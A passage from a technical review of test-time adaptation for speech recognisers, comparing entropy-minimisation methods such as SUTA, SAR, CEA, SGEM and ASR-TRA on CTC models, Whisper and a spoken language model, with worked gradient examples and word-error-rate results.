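3. Compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and move a chosen subset of the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
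4. Run the recording through the changed model and update again, about ten times in all.
5. Run the recording through the model a last time and decode the transcript.
6. Restore the source weights.

The published methods differ mainly in the loss, in which frames contribute to it, and in which weights may change.

### From a batch of images to the frames of an utterance

The basic loss comes from Tent, which lowers the average entropy of an image classifier's predictions. Wang and colleagues note that with only one prediction, the model can do this trivially by giving all the probability to whichever class already leads. To guard against this, they lower the entropy of a batch of images together, through parameters that all the images share.

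A single utterance can serve as a batch because it contains many frames. A three-second clip gives a CTC model almost 150, all processed with the same weights. A weight change that makes the model surer of some letters will therefore also affect its scores in other frames, including those it gets wrong. Without shared weights, adapting to a single recording could only make the model surer of its existing transcript.

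Tent has had mixed results on speech. Liu and colleagues applied it to wav2vec 2.0 Base, updating the scales and shifts of the layer-normalisation layers ten times per utterance, and WER on the noisy CHiME-3 recordings fell from 31.2% to 28.0%. Dong and colleagues found almost no effect with the same model on their version of CHiME-3, where WER went from 34.2% to 34.1%. The size and number of the updates may account for the difference, since steps that are too small barely change the model.

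### SUTA

In *Listen, Adapt, Better WER*, Lin and colleagues introduced Single-Utterance Test-time Adaptation (SUTA), which they believed to be the first test-time adaptation method for speech recognition. It starts from Tent's entropy loss but leaves out every frame in which the blank is the most probable class, because blanks make up most of a CTC model's output and would otherwise dominate the average.

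SUTA adds a second loss, called minimum class confusion. For each pair of different classes, it multiplies their probabilities in every frame and adds up the products:

confusion = Σ over frames Σ over pairs j ≠ k of pⱼ × pₖ

A product is large only when two classes both have a substantial share of the probability. Because the probabilities in a frame add up to 1, the total for one frame is 1 − Σ p². It is 0 if one class has all the probability and about 0.67 if three classes are equally likely. Entropy also reaches its minimum and maximum at these points, so the two losses favour the same outcome, though they differ in how strongly they affect each frame. *SUTA-LM* (Huang, Lin and Lee, 2025) notes that the official SUTA code also reweights the confusion loss, a step missing from the published formula.

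The combined loss is

loss = 0.3 × entropy + 0.7 × confusion

Combining entropy and confusion lowered WER only slightly on CHiME-3. Lin and colleagues measured 25.5% with entropy alone, 25.4% with confusion alone and 25.0% with both.

### Temperature smoothing

Much more of the improvement comes from temperature smoothing, in which SUTA divides all the scores by 2.5 before computing the probabilities for the loss. The example frame with scores of 4, 2 and 0 had an entropy of 0.44 nats. Dividing its scores by 2.5 gives 1.6, 0.8 and 0, with probabilities of 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12. This raises the entropy to 0.91 nats without changing the order of the classes.

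It may seem odd to make predictions less certain in a method designed to make them more certain. The reason lies in the gradient. Raising the top score slightly lowers the entropy at a rate of

pull = p × (H + ln p) / T

where p is the probability of the top class, H is the entropy and T is the temperature. This rate measures how much influence a frame has on the update. A second frame, with scores of 10, 2 and 0, shows what happens when the model is already sure:

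| Scores | Entropy at T = 1 | Pull at T = 1 | Entropy at T = 2.5 | Pull at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 10, 2, 0 | 0.0035 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Smoothing reduces the less certain frame's influence from about 80 times that of the more certain one to about 1.4 times. Lin and colleagues argue that uncertain frames can push the update in an unreliable direction, so frames the model probably gets right should keep some influence.

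With temperature smoothing, SUTA lowered the word error rate on CHiME-3 from 31.2% to 25.0%. Without smoothing (a temperature of 1), it lowered the rate only to 29.9%. Temperatures of 2 and 3 gave 25.6% and 25.5%, so the exact value is not critical.

### Which weights to change

SUTA updates the layer-normalisation parameters and the convolutional front end, but nearly all the benefit comes from updating the front end. Updating the front end alone gave a word error rate of 25.1% on CHiME-3, almost the same as updating both.

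Updating every weight gave 26.7%. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with their own method on singing. WER was 52.4% when they updated only the normalisation parameters, 50.1% when they also updated the front end, and 51.2% when they updated the whole model. Updating the normalisation parameters and front end changes 4.6 million of wav2vec 2.0 Base's roughly 90 million parameters. A few seconds of audio probably can't constrain all 90 million, so many possible changes would lower the loss without making the transcript more accurate.

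Short clips constrain the model even less. A clip of one or two words contains few different letters, so adaptation can lower the entropy simply by making those letters more likely everywhere. Lin and colleagues report that SUTA still reduced errors by about 12% on clips shorter than two seconds, compared with about 17.5% on longer ones.

SUTA also lowered WER from 8.6% to 7.3% on clean audiobook recordings like those in the training data, where there was no obvious shift. Lin and colleagues chose their settings using transcripts of audiobook speech with added Gaussian noise, then used the same settings for every other dataset, so the gain on CHiME-3 did not depend on tuning to that dataset.

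Lin and colleagues also tested a simpler loss as a baseline, and it did much worse. They trained the model on its own greedy transcript as a pseudo-label, which they refreshed after each update, and WER on CHiME-3 only fell to 30.4%. The baseline deteriorated drastically when they updated more than the normalisation parameters, probably because the model was learning its own mistakes. A letter with a probability of 0.4 counts the same in a greedy transcript as one with a probability of 0.99, whereas entropy reflects the difference.

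### Dropping uncertain predictions

Smoothing reduces the relative influence of uncertain frames, while a method from image recognition removes uncertain predictions from the loss altogether. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that when Tent began to collapse, the gradient suddenly grew very large and then shrank almost to zero. They concluded that a few noisy images with large gradients caused the collapse.

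SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation) updates the model only on images whose prediction entropy is below a threshold. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the threshold is 0.4 × ln 1000, or about 2.8 nats. A threshold on the gradient itself would be more direct, but gradients differ in scale between models, while entropy always lies between 0 and the logarithm of the number of classes.

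Some confident images also have large gradients, so the filter misses them. SAR therefore adds a second protection:

minimise over weights θ the maximum of entropy(θ + ε), for changes ε no larger than ρ

The method first shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the entropy fastest. It then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights around which the entropy changes little, so one bad update does less harm.

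On heavily corrupted images that arrived one class at a time, a network with layer normalisation reached 47.6% accuracy with plain entropy minimisation, 53.1% with the filter and 54.5% with both protections. Niu and colleagues kept the filter in *Adapt in the Wild*, their 2025 extension of SAR, and added penalties on the network's internal features.

### CEA and the case for uncertain frames

Liu and colleagues argue that the filter is unsuitable for speech. Before adaptation, 59% of the frames that wav2vec 2.0 labelled as letters had high entropy (more than 0.4 times the maximum), compared with 36% of the frames it labelled blank. For a different recogniser with a larger vocabulary, the shares were 70% and 50%. A filter like SAR's would therefore exclude most of the frames that spell the words.

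Two qualifications weaken the argument. Liu and colleagues treat blank frames as silence, which they acknowledge is only approximate, since a CTC model also predicts blanks between letters while someone is speaking. More importantly, the model still predicts a letter for each frame dropped from the loss, and updates based on other frames may improve that prediction. The filter's main drawback is that it leaves fewer frames to learn from, which matters more in a short recording than in a long stream of images.

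Their alternative is Confidence Enhanced Adaptation (CEA), which keeps all the letter frames and gives the uncertain ones more weight. The loss multiplies each frame's entropy H by

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−H))

and blank frames get a weight of 0. A frame with no entropy has a weight of 0.5. With 32 classes, the highest possible entropy is ln 32, which gives a weight of 32/33, or about 0.97. The most uncertain frame therefore counts less than twice as much as the most certain one. By comparison, unsmoothed entropy already gave the frame with scores of 4, 2 and 0 about 80 times as much influence as the surer frame. CEA's weight, treated as fixed during an update, would raise that to about 100 times.

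CEA first minimises this weighted entropy by updating the front end and the Transformer's normalisation parameters. A second stage then updates only normalisation parameters, and adds a penalty for short-term consistency:

loss = Σ H + 0.3 × Σ ‖z at frame i + k − 1, minus z at frame i‖

Here z is a frame's internal vector after mixing with those of other frames, and k is the length of a short window. The penalty applies when the model predicts a letter for frame i. A vowel or consonant usually lasts for several frames, so those frames should have similar vectors. Liu and colleagues run this stage second because forcing noisy frames to resemble each other too early could worsen the model's predictions.

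### How much CEA adds

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on wav2vec 2.0, with ten updates each and greedy decoding. This selection of their results gives WER; the Vietnamese row is the mean for four speakers:

| Test | Unadapted | Tent | SAR | SUTA | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, middle level | 39.5% | 32.2% | 35.0% | 24.6% | 24.0% |
| Air conditioner, 0 dB | 65.0% | 56.6% | 59.9% | 41.2% | 40.6% |
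| Vietnamese accents in English | 34.8% | 31.7% | 33.4% | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| Singing, Base model | 60.1% | 56.1% | 57.2% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| Singing, Large model | 38.8% | 33.2% | 38.2% | 33.6% | 31.2% |

The two speech-specific methods, CEA and SUTA, usually help far more than those designed for images, but their results differ little. Averaged over clean speech and five levels of Gaussian noise, CEA had a WER of 24.8% and SUTA 25.1%. For 20 speakers with Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Spanish or Vietnamese as their first language, their error rates never differed by more than 0.4 points.

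CEA has a clearer lead on singing, especially with the Large model, where even Tent did slightly better than SUTA. However, Liu and colleagues used transcribed songs from the same collection to choose CEA's settings for singing, and a developer would not have such transcripts if users started singing unexpectedly.

The ablation, in which they removed one part of CEA at a time, doesn't show that the weight is responsible for these gains:

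| Version | Noise | Accent | Singing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.0% | 23.0% | 50.1% |
| Without short-term consistency | 25.1% | 23.4% | 51.0% |
| Without the weighted-entropy stage | 35.9% | 26.9% | 54.5% |

Removing the weighted-entropy stage worsens recognition considerably, but that stage is also the only one that updates the front end. SUTA's results show how much updating the front end matters by itself. A fairer test of the weighting would keep the stage and give all letter frames equal weight.

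The weight may add nothing under noise. Without the consistency penalty, CEA had a WER of 25.1%, slightly worse than SUTA's 24.6% at the same noise level. On singing, adding the penalty to SUTA lowered its WER from 51.3% to 50.9%, still higher than CEA's 50.1%.

Liu and colleagues also varied which frames contribute to the first stage. On the singing test, WER was 50.1% with letter frames, 50.6% with all frames and 51.7% with only blank frames. Updating on blank frames alone still lowered WER by 8.4 points from 60.1%, which is surprising if the uncertain letter frames hold essential information. A front-end correction that suits the blank frames evidently suits many of the letter frames too.

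### Which frames to trust

SAR, SUTA and CEA differ in how they treat uncertain predictions. SAR adapts only on predictions with entropy below a threshold. SUTA includes every letter frame in its entropy loss, but uses smoothing so that the confident frames keep their influence. CEA gives extra weight to the frames with the least certain predictions.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, SAR usually did worse than Tent, which they take as evidence against filtering. Dong and colleagues got better results with SAR than with Tent. With Gaussian noise, its average WER was 26.2%, compared with 28.0% for Tent and 28.2% for the unadapted model. SAR's results changed when they mixed the noise conditions, which suggests that it kept its updates from one utterance to the next, whereas Tent started afresh each time. Neither study tests the filter alone, since SAR also includes the protection against sharp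 changes in entropy.

SUTA and CEA treat uncertain frames in opposite ways, but the choice of frames seems to matter little in practice. When Dong and colleagues ran both methods, the WERs for Gaussian noise were 18.6% for SUTA and 18.5% for CEA, and both had 26.8% on CHiME-3. On HuBERT Large, a bigger CTC model, their Gaussian averages were identical.

SUTA and CEA both update the front end, take about ten steps and reset afterwards, and these similarities are more likely to explain their success than their differences are. Smoothing clearly matters within SUTA, but CEA performs as well with no smoothing in its published formulas. CEA changes the normalisation parameters in steps at least ten times as large as SUTA's, which may partly compensate for the lack of smoothing.

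### SGEM and whole sequences

SUTA and CEA score each frame separately, but a recogniser's output is a sequence, and a letter that looks likely by itself may be implausible in the word around it. *SGEM* (sequential-level generalised entropy minimisation; Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses beam search to bring that context into adaptation.

The method first looks for the most plausible transcript, keeping five candidates and adding a language-model score with a weight of 0.3. It then passes that transcript back through the recogniser to get the scores for the loss. This second pass makes most sense for models whose predictions depend on earlier outputs. In a plain CTC model, the scores depend only on the audio, so passing back a different transcript changes much less.

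SGEM replaces ordinary entropy with a more general form, Rényi entropy:

Hₐ = ln(Σ pᵃ) / (1 − a)

As a approaches 1, Rényi entropy becomes ordinary entropy. As a grows without limit, Rényi entropy becomes −ln p for the top class, which is the pseudo-label loss. For CTC models, Kim and colleagues set a to 1.5, which gives a loss between those two. The smoothed frame from the earlier example has an ordinary entropy of 0.91, a Rényi entropy of 0.84 and a pseudo-label loss of 0.50.

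A second loss, negative sampling, penalises the probability assigned to very unlikely classes. SGEM counts a class as unlikely if its unsmoothed probability is below 0.4 divided by the number of classes, or 1.25% for 32 classes. This lowers the probability of unlikely letters without requiring a choice among the plausible ones.

These additions brought a modest improvement. Across 12 datasets, the CTC model had an average WER of 41.4% before adaptation, 34.1% with SUTA and 33.4% with SGEM. On CHiME-3, the generalised entropy alone gave a WER of 24.9%, negative sampling brought it to 24.8% and beam search to 24.7%. Kim and colleagues also chose their settings on CHiME-3, so even these small gains may be overstated. Dong and colleagues later measured 27.2% for SGEM on CHiME-3, slightly worse than the 26.8% for SUTA and CEA.

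### Why confidence can rise while the words stay wrong

If the second letter is correct in the frame with scores of 4, 2 and 0, the entropy gradient still raises the first letter's score, so the frame's own update makes the error worse. Adaptation can correct the error only if updates from other frames change the shared weights in a way that also helps this frame.

This requires two things: enough of the other predictions must be right, and the same change must help many frames. Liu and colleagues suggest the second condition as the reason that their method worked better on Gaussian noise, which affects every frame in a similar way, than on accents or singing. Their results for an air conditioner and for babble, the sound of many people talking, fit both conditions:

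| SNR | Air conditioner, unadapted | With SUTA | Errors removed | Babble, unadapted | With SUTA | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 28.1% | 17.7% | 37% | 66.6% | 55.5% | 17% |
| 0 dB | 65.0% | 41.2% | 37% | 94.7% | 88.6% | 6% |
| −10 dB | 94.2% | 82.7% | 12% | 111.2% | 109.2% | 2% |

With air-conditioner noise, SUTA removes over a third of the errors, but its benefit shrinks once the noise is loud enough that most words are wrong. The type of noise also matters. Babble at 10 dB and the air conditioner at 0 dB leave the unadapted model with almost the same WER, yet SUTA removes less than half as large a share of the errors in babble. Babble may be harder to adapt to because voices change from moment to moment, and because the model may be confidently recognising words from the wrong person. CEA did no better in the worst babble, with a WER of 110.3%.

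Confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy before any adaptation. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (Fang, Xie and Liu, 2026) selected the 100 noisy clips on which Whisper-Tiny was most confident. The model's WER on them was 83.6%, higher than on the full test set. SUTA raised it to 122.4%, while SGEM lowered it to 63.0%. CTC models may not show the same pattern, because Whisper is autoregressive and can repeat a phrase with great confidence. Still, the result is a strong reason for caution about any method that assumes the most confident predictions are the safest.

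Entropy minimisation can lead a CTC model to output an empty transcript. SUTA's entropy loss ignores blank frames, so a frame stops contributing once its prediction changes from a letter to a blank. Dong and colleagues note that a model can minimise this kind of loss by predicting blanks everywhere. SUTA's confusion loss does not prevent this, because it is also zero when the model predicts a blank with certainty at every frame. SUTA takes only ten small steps before resetting the model, which makes this outcome less likely.

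Overconfidence can do harm even when the greedy transcript doesn't change. In beam search with a language model, Huang and colleagues rank each candidate by the logarithm of its acoustic probability plus half the logarithm of its language-model probability. Suppose the recogniser gives a wrong letter a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.3, an advantage of ln 2, or 0.69, for the wrong letter. If the language model gives the right word eight times the probability of the wrong one, it contributes half of ln 8, or 1.04, and the right word ranks higher. Now suppose adaptation sharpens the recogniser's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05. The wrong letter's advantage grows to ln 18, or 2.89, which exceeds the language model's 1.04, so the wrong word ranks higher.

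Huang and colleagues measured this kind of interference on Spanish-accented English. The source model had a WER of 21.6%, which fell to 17.7% with SUTA alone and 15.4% with the language model alone. Adding SUTA before the language model raised the WER from 15.4% to 16.5%. In heavy Gaussian noise, however, the combination had a WER of 27.3%, better than either method alone. Kim and colleagues found an extreme case with noise from neighbours. SGEM lowered WER from 119.2% to 110.5% with greedy decoding, but raised it from 91.6% to 106.7% with a language model.

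The number of updates should depend on the recording. In Huang and colleagues' tests with a language model, the best number was eight for Gaussian noise, two for TED talks and one for the Spanish accent. Their method, SUTA-LM, keeps the versions of the recogniser whose average confidence is at least about 95% and selects the one whose greedy transcript the language model assigns the highest probability. It then decodes with the language model.

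SUTA-LM reached an average WER of 19.9% across 18 datasets, compared with 21.3% for SUTA alone and 21.1% when SUTA always took the full number of steps before language-model decoding. Picking at random among the sufficiently confident versions raised WER on the Spanish accent from 15.1% to 16.3%. All of those versions had passed the same confidence test, so the language model separated the better transcripts from the worse ones.

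*LI-TTA* (2024) uses a separate language model to correct the recogniser's transcript, then trains the recogniser on the correction together with the usual adaptation loss. The correction provides information that the recogniser's own confidence cannot, but because the language model has no access to the audio, it may replace an unusual but correct word with a more common one.

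## Adapting models that generate text token by token

An autoregressive model such as Whisper predicts each token based partly on its earlier output, so a small change in the weights can make it generate a different token and change the probabilities for every token after that. An update therefore affects both the model's confidence in each token of a given transcript and which transcript it produces.

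### Entropy over whole transcripts

The quantity to lower is the model's uncertainty about the complete transcript, y:

H = −Σ over all transcripts of P(y) × ln P(y)

No computer can add up this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible transcripts of exactly ten tokens.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, prove that a simple estimate of H, the entropy of the model's distribution over whole transcripts, is correct on average. The estimate, S(y), is the sum of the entropies of the next-token distributions that the decoder computes while sampling one transcript y. Given the earlier tokens, the average of −ln P for the next token is by definition the entropy of that token's distribution. Averaging this entropy over the possible earlier tokens and summing over positions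 gives H.

The entropy is therefore

H = Σ P(y) × S(y)

and the weights affect both factors. The product rule gives

gradient of H = Σ S(y) × gradient of P(y) + Σ P(y) × gradient of S(y)

The gradient of P(y) equals P(y) times the gradient of ln P(y). Substituting this turns both sums into averages over transcripts sampled from the model:

gradient of H = average of [S(y) × gradient of ln P(y)] + average of [gradient of S(y)]

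The part with ln P(y) is the token-level policy-gradient term. Policy gradients come from reinforcement learning, where they make outputs with a higher reward more likely. Here, the reward is higher when the model is less uncertain along the transcript. The other part is the token-level entropy term, which treats the transcript as fixed and makes the model more certain of each token in it.

### A worked example

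Suppose the first token is either A or B, each with a probability of 0.5. The rest of the transcript has an entropy of 0.1 nats after A and 0.7 nats after B. The first row has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. S is therefore 0.79 for A and 1.39 for B, and H is 1.09.

The entropy term measures how changing P(A) would affect each row's entropy. The first row's entropy is at its maximum when the two tokens are equally likely, so its slope there is zero. The entropies of the continuations don't depend on P(A), so the entropy term is 0 and does not favor A.

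The policy-gradient term is 0.79 − 1.39 = −0.6. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises P(A). Recalculating H confirms that this is the right direction to lower it. Raising P(A) to 0.6 lowers H to 1.01, and lowering P(A) to 0.4 raises H to 1.13, although the first row has the same entropy in both cases.

The entropy term can even favour the wrong option. If P(A) starts at 0.4, the term is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, and descent on this term alone favours B because B is already more probable. The full gradient is 0.41 − 0.6 = −0.19, which still favours A.

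A may still be the wrong word, since the exact gradient only guarantees a direction that lowers entropy. Short transcripts also have fewer rows to add up, so in principle the model could lower its entropy by stopping early, much as a CTC model can by predicting blanks.

### What earlier methods left out

Most earlier methods decode one transcript greedily, hold it fixed and apply only the entropy term. Kim, Liu and their colleagues did this when they extended SGEM and CEA to transducers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) does the same for mathematical reasoning in text, and *SLM-TTA* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does so for a spoken language model.

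*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests several versions on text models. EM-RL-token minimizes S(y) by reinforcement learning, so it has only the policy-gradient term. EM-RL-sequence does the same with −ln P(y), and Huang and colleagues show that it was already exact. The probabilities of all transcripts add up to 1, so the gradient of ln P(y) averages to zero. The other term therefore vanishes, and the policy-gradient term is enough.

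| Loss | Terms in the gradient | Exact? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each row, transcript held fixed | Entropy term | No | SGEM and CEA on transducers, *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Wu and colleagues |
| Row entropies as a cost | Policy-gradient term | No | EM-RL-token |
| −ln P(y) as a cost | Policy-gradient term | Yes | EM-RL-sequence |
| Row entropies, both as a cost and directly | Both | Yes | Huang and colleagues' token-level method |

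Incomplete losses can still be useful. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* reports better reasoning after as few as ten updates, but also that lowering the entropy beyond a certain point may make reasoning worse. The entropy term is also still used on its own. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Sentence-Level Dysarthric Audio-Visual Speech Recognition via Test-Time Adaptation*, applied SGEM's token-level loss to Mandarin speakers with dysarthria, using recognisers that process both sound and lip video. One of the recognisers has an autoregressive decoder. They report statistically significant reductions in character error rate for speakers absent from the training data. In one example, the recogniser had transcribed a two-character Mandarin word as a repeated word in Hindi script. After adaptation, its output had the first character right and the second wrong.

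Speech recognition also has an older method that works with whole transcripts. *Robust Unsupervised Adaptation of a Speech Recogniser Using Entropy Minimisation* (Van Dalen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses beam search to find the five most probable transcripts of each recording and minimises the entropy summed over that list. Using a short list creates a problem, because the model can lower the sum by moving probability to transcripts that are not on the list. For example, if a list has two transcripts with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, they contribute 0.68 nats to the entropy. Cutting both probabilities to a tenth lowers this to 0.18, although the two transcripts now have a total probability of only 0.05. The method prevents this by dividing the sum by the total probability on the list. The same cut then raises the loss from 1.37 to 3.67.

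In tests on 100 new speakers, with simulated noise and distance from the microphone, using the entropy loss to adapt to one minute of a person's speech lowered WER on other recordings of that person from 24.4% to 20.1%. Training on the single best transcript as a pseudo-label lowered it only to 22.6%. Training on the correct transcripts lowered it to 19.0%, so the entropy loss achieved about four-fifths of the reduction from full supervision.

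### Adapting Whisper

Huang and colleagues tested their exact losses on Whisper-base, which has about 74 million parameters. The procedure takes ten update steps for each recording. Each step samples 16 candidate transcripts from the current model, computes the loss and updates only the layer-normalisation parameters in the encoder and decoder. The procedure then transcribes the recording with greedy decoding and restores the source weights. The researchers chose the settings on Common Voice recordings and used them unchanged in every test.

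The baseline takes a single greedy transcript and applies the entropy term alone. These are the average WERs:

| Test | Unadapted | Entropy term, greedy transcript | Exact, −ln P(y) as cost | Exact, row entropies | Row entropies with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten noises at 10 dB | 22.5% | 21.9% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Six non-native accents in English | 19.4% | 18.8% | 17.7% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
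| Seven languages other than English | 24.6% | 24.1% | 24.2% | 24.1% | 22.6% |

The exact loss based on row entropies does slightly better than the other exact loss in each test. Huang and colleagues suggest that it gives more detailed guidance because each row covers the whole vocabulary, while −ln P(y) uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

The version with the lowest error rates is no longer exact, because it replaces the 16 random samples with the 16 most probable transcripts found by beam search. Leaving out less likely transcripts biases the gradient. The unbiased version accounts for about half of the total improvement under noise and almost three-quarters on accents. Across the seven languages, it accounts for only a quarter, and its average is practically the same as the baseline's. The corrected mathematics therefore explains much of the benefit for noise and accents,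 but the gain in other languages comes mainly from better candidates. Beam search also lowers WER without any adaptation.

The advantage over the baseline was clearest on Spanish-accented English, where the greedy method raised WER from 18.3% to 19.5%, while the exact token-level loss lowered it to 17.6% and the beam-search version to 15.2%. In Gaussian noise, WER kept falling as the number of steps rose from 1 to 20, and the beam-search version also helped on smaller and larger Whisper models.

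Adaptation sometimes ended a repetition loop. For a recording of "a quarter past 10 half past", the source model wrote a few numbers and then kept repeating the number 5, while the adapted model transcribed the phrase correctly. In another recording, adaptation changed "in a fleet and agent" to "an athlete and a giant". These are selected examples, and Huang and colleagues do not count loops before and after adaptation. They also do not report missing words separately, so readers cannot tell whether the model had begun to stop early.

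### Why one sample is not enough

The policy-gradient term is right on average but can be badly wrong for an individual sample. In the worked example, sampling A gives a value of 2 × 0.79, or about +1.6, for the gradient with respect to P(A), and sampling B gives about −2.8. These average to −0.6, which would raise P(A), but a single sample of A lowers it. The update minimizes entropy, which is never negative, so it makes any transcript sampled alone less likely.

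With several candidates, Huang and colleagues subtract the mean entropy of the others from each candidate's entropy. If one sample is A and the other is B, the difference is −0.6 for A and +0.6 for B, so both samples push the model towards A. If both samples are A, the two entropies cancel and the policy-gradient term is zero.

Huang and colleagues found this pattern in tests on Gaussian noise, Spanish accents and Polish, in which they varied the number of candidates from 1 to 64. With a single candidate, where subtraction is impossible, the full loss did worse than the entropy term alone, but with several candidates it did better. The entropy term alone gave nearly the same results for any number of candidates. A developer who can run only one candidate per step is therefore better off with the entropy term alone.

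### Replacing confidence with an outside score

All of these losses depend on the model's own probabilities, which is a serious weakness if Whisper is confidently wrong, as it was on the 100 noisy clips that Fang and colleagues selected for high confidence. Their method, ASR-TRA, keeps the policy gradient but replaces the entropy with a score from CLAP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches a sound.

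ASR-TRA first transcribes the recording normally. It then places four trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the decoder's input and samples four more transcripts. CLAP scores all five transcripts, and ASR-TRA updates the soft prompt and the model's weights to make those with above-average scores more likely. It then transcribes the recording again and resets the prompt and weights.

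On the 100 confident clips, Whisper-Tiny's WER fell from 83.6% to 45.2%. Averaged over eight kinds of noise, it fell from 32.7% to 28.6%, compared with 30.2% for SGEM. On accented speech it fell from 32.1% to 28.2%, but WER for Korean speakers rose slightly, from 13.4% to 13.8%.

CLAP's scores are only a moderate guide to accuracy. Their rank correlation with WER was −0.43, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with fewer errors. CLAP also mainly supports English. Fang and colleagues tried the language model DeepSeek V3 as the judge instead. On Whisper-Base in Gaussian noise, this gave a WER of 30.2%, compared with 33.4% for CLAP, but took more than seven times as long. Like the language model in LI-TTA, DeepSeek V3 judges the text without access to the audio.

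It is unclear whether ASR-TRA or the exact entropy gradient works better. The two papers report unadapted WERs of 45.1% and 37.4% for Whisper-Tiny on what should be nearly the same test, LibriSpeech with Gaussian noise at 10 dB. Their decoding or scoring must differ, so their improvements are not directly comparable.

### Spoken language models

Wu and colleagues adapted Phi-4-Multimodal, a spoken language model, by updating 2.58 million of its 5.6 billion parameters (under 0.05%). These parameters are in the normalisation layers and the convolutional layers that shorten the audio. The model first answers a batch of five recordings that share a task. The researchers then update the parameters in up to five steps to lower the entropy of the answers, run the model on the batch again and reset it.

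The researchers tested the models on background noise without echo, at a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 to 5 dB, and on weaker noise, at 10 to 20 dB, combined with reverberation from simulated rooms. They scored translation between English and either German or Chinese with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation (higher is better). For question answering they used AIR-Bench, which covers 19 kinds of audio task.

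| Task and measure | Noise, unadapted | Noise, adapted | Reverberation, unadapted | Reverberation, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, WER | 5.8% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Translation into English, BLEU | 25.3 | 27.0 | 19.1 | 21.3 |
| Translation from English, BLEU | 31.4 | 33.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Question answering, accuracy | 36.1% | 36.8% | 33.0% | 33.8% |

Reverberation combined with weak noise harmed recognition far more than stronger noise alone. Ginjala and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3-ASR, which strong reverberation barely affected, so the relative harm depends on the model and on how researchers simulate the rooms. Adaptation removed about 20% of the recognition errors under reverberation and 14% under noise alone. It still left a WER of 26%, which is too high for most uses.

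Training on pseudo-labels, the model's own answers, did worse than minimizing entropy in nearly every comparison. Under reverberation, pseudo-labels lowered WER by 4.0 points, while the entropy loss lowered it by 6.4. Wu and colleagues used one greedy answer and only the entropy term, and Huang and colleagues tested the full gradient only on Whisper, so it is still unknown whether the policy-gradient term would help a spoken language model.

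The same model can also improve without any change to its weights. In *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025) included 12 transcribed recordings, about 50 seconds of speech in total, in Phi-4-Multimodal's prompt. This lowered WER by an average of 1.2 percentage points, a relative reduction of 19.7%, across a range of English collections. The method requires correct transcripts, so it falls outside test-time adaptation, but a dictation app could obtain them by asking a new user to read a few sentences aloud.

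### When a confidence threshold helps

Wu and colleagues also tried learning only from tokens the model was confident about. The loss includes a token only if the probability of the model's top choice meets a threshold, and the method skips the update if no token qualifies. They compared thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 with using no threshold.

For recognition in noise without echo, the threshold helped mainly by preventing extra steps from raising the WER. Without a threshold, WER fell to 5.2% after three steps but rose to 5.5% after five. With a threshold of 0.8, it kept falling to 5.0%. The exact value made little difference, since 0.5 and 0.9 also gave 5.0%.

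On other tasks, a threshold of 0.8 reduced the gains, from 1.7 to 1.2 BLEU points for translation into English and from 0.7 to 0.4 percentage points for question answering. Under reverberation, even recognition did best with no threshold. Wu and colleagues suggest that when the model is less accurate, too few tokens meet the threshold to provide a useful update. Liu and colleagues raised a similar objection to SAR's filter.

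A live system would have to choose its threshold without knowing how much the sound had deteriorated. The reported gains use the best threshold for each test, so they are probably somewhat higher than a fixed threshold would achieve.

Token confidence has another limitation in an autoregressive model. If the decoder has output "chicken" instead of "kitchen", it may still assign very high probability to the words that follow. In a repetition loop, it may assign a probability close to 1 to the next repeat. A confidence threshold would keep those tokens in the loss.

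Confidence also depends on whether the audio contains enough evidence. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, tested how well uncertainty identified wrong answers from four open models on five benchmarks. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing the audio lowered AUROC by 0.101 on average, compared with 0.010 for removing the question. Silence is a more drastic change than noise, but the result suggests that confidence may become less useful as a filter when the recording is poor.

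### Question answering

The gain in question answering from 36.1% to 36.8% is about one extra correct answer per 145 questions. It is the best result among 24 combinations of loss, threshold and number of steps, so some of it may be luck. The starting accuracy is low, since the questions have at most four options and guessing would get at least a quarter right. Making the model more confident in its answers won't teach it to recognize an instrument or emotion that it cannot already identify.

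The answer format may also matter. Wu and colleagues asked the model to answer in a full sentence instead of with a letter. Only a few tokens in such a sentence determine which option the model has chosen, but the loss also includes the entropy of all the others. Wu and colleagues describe the method as preserving instruction-following, but they report only task scores and did not test refusals.

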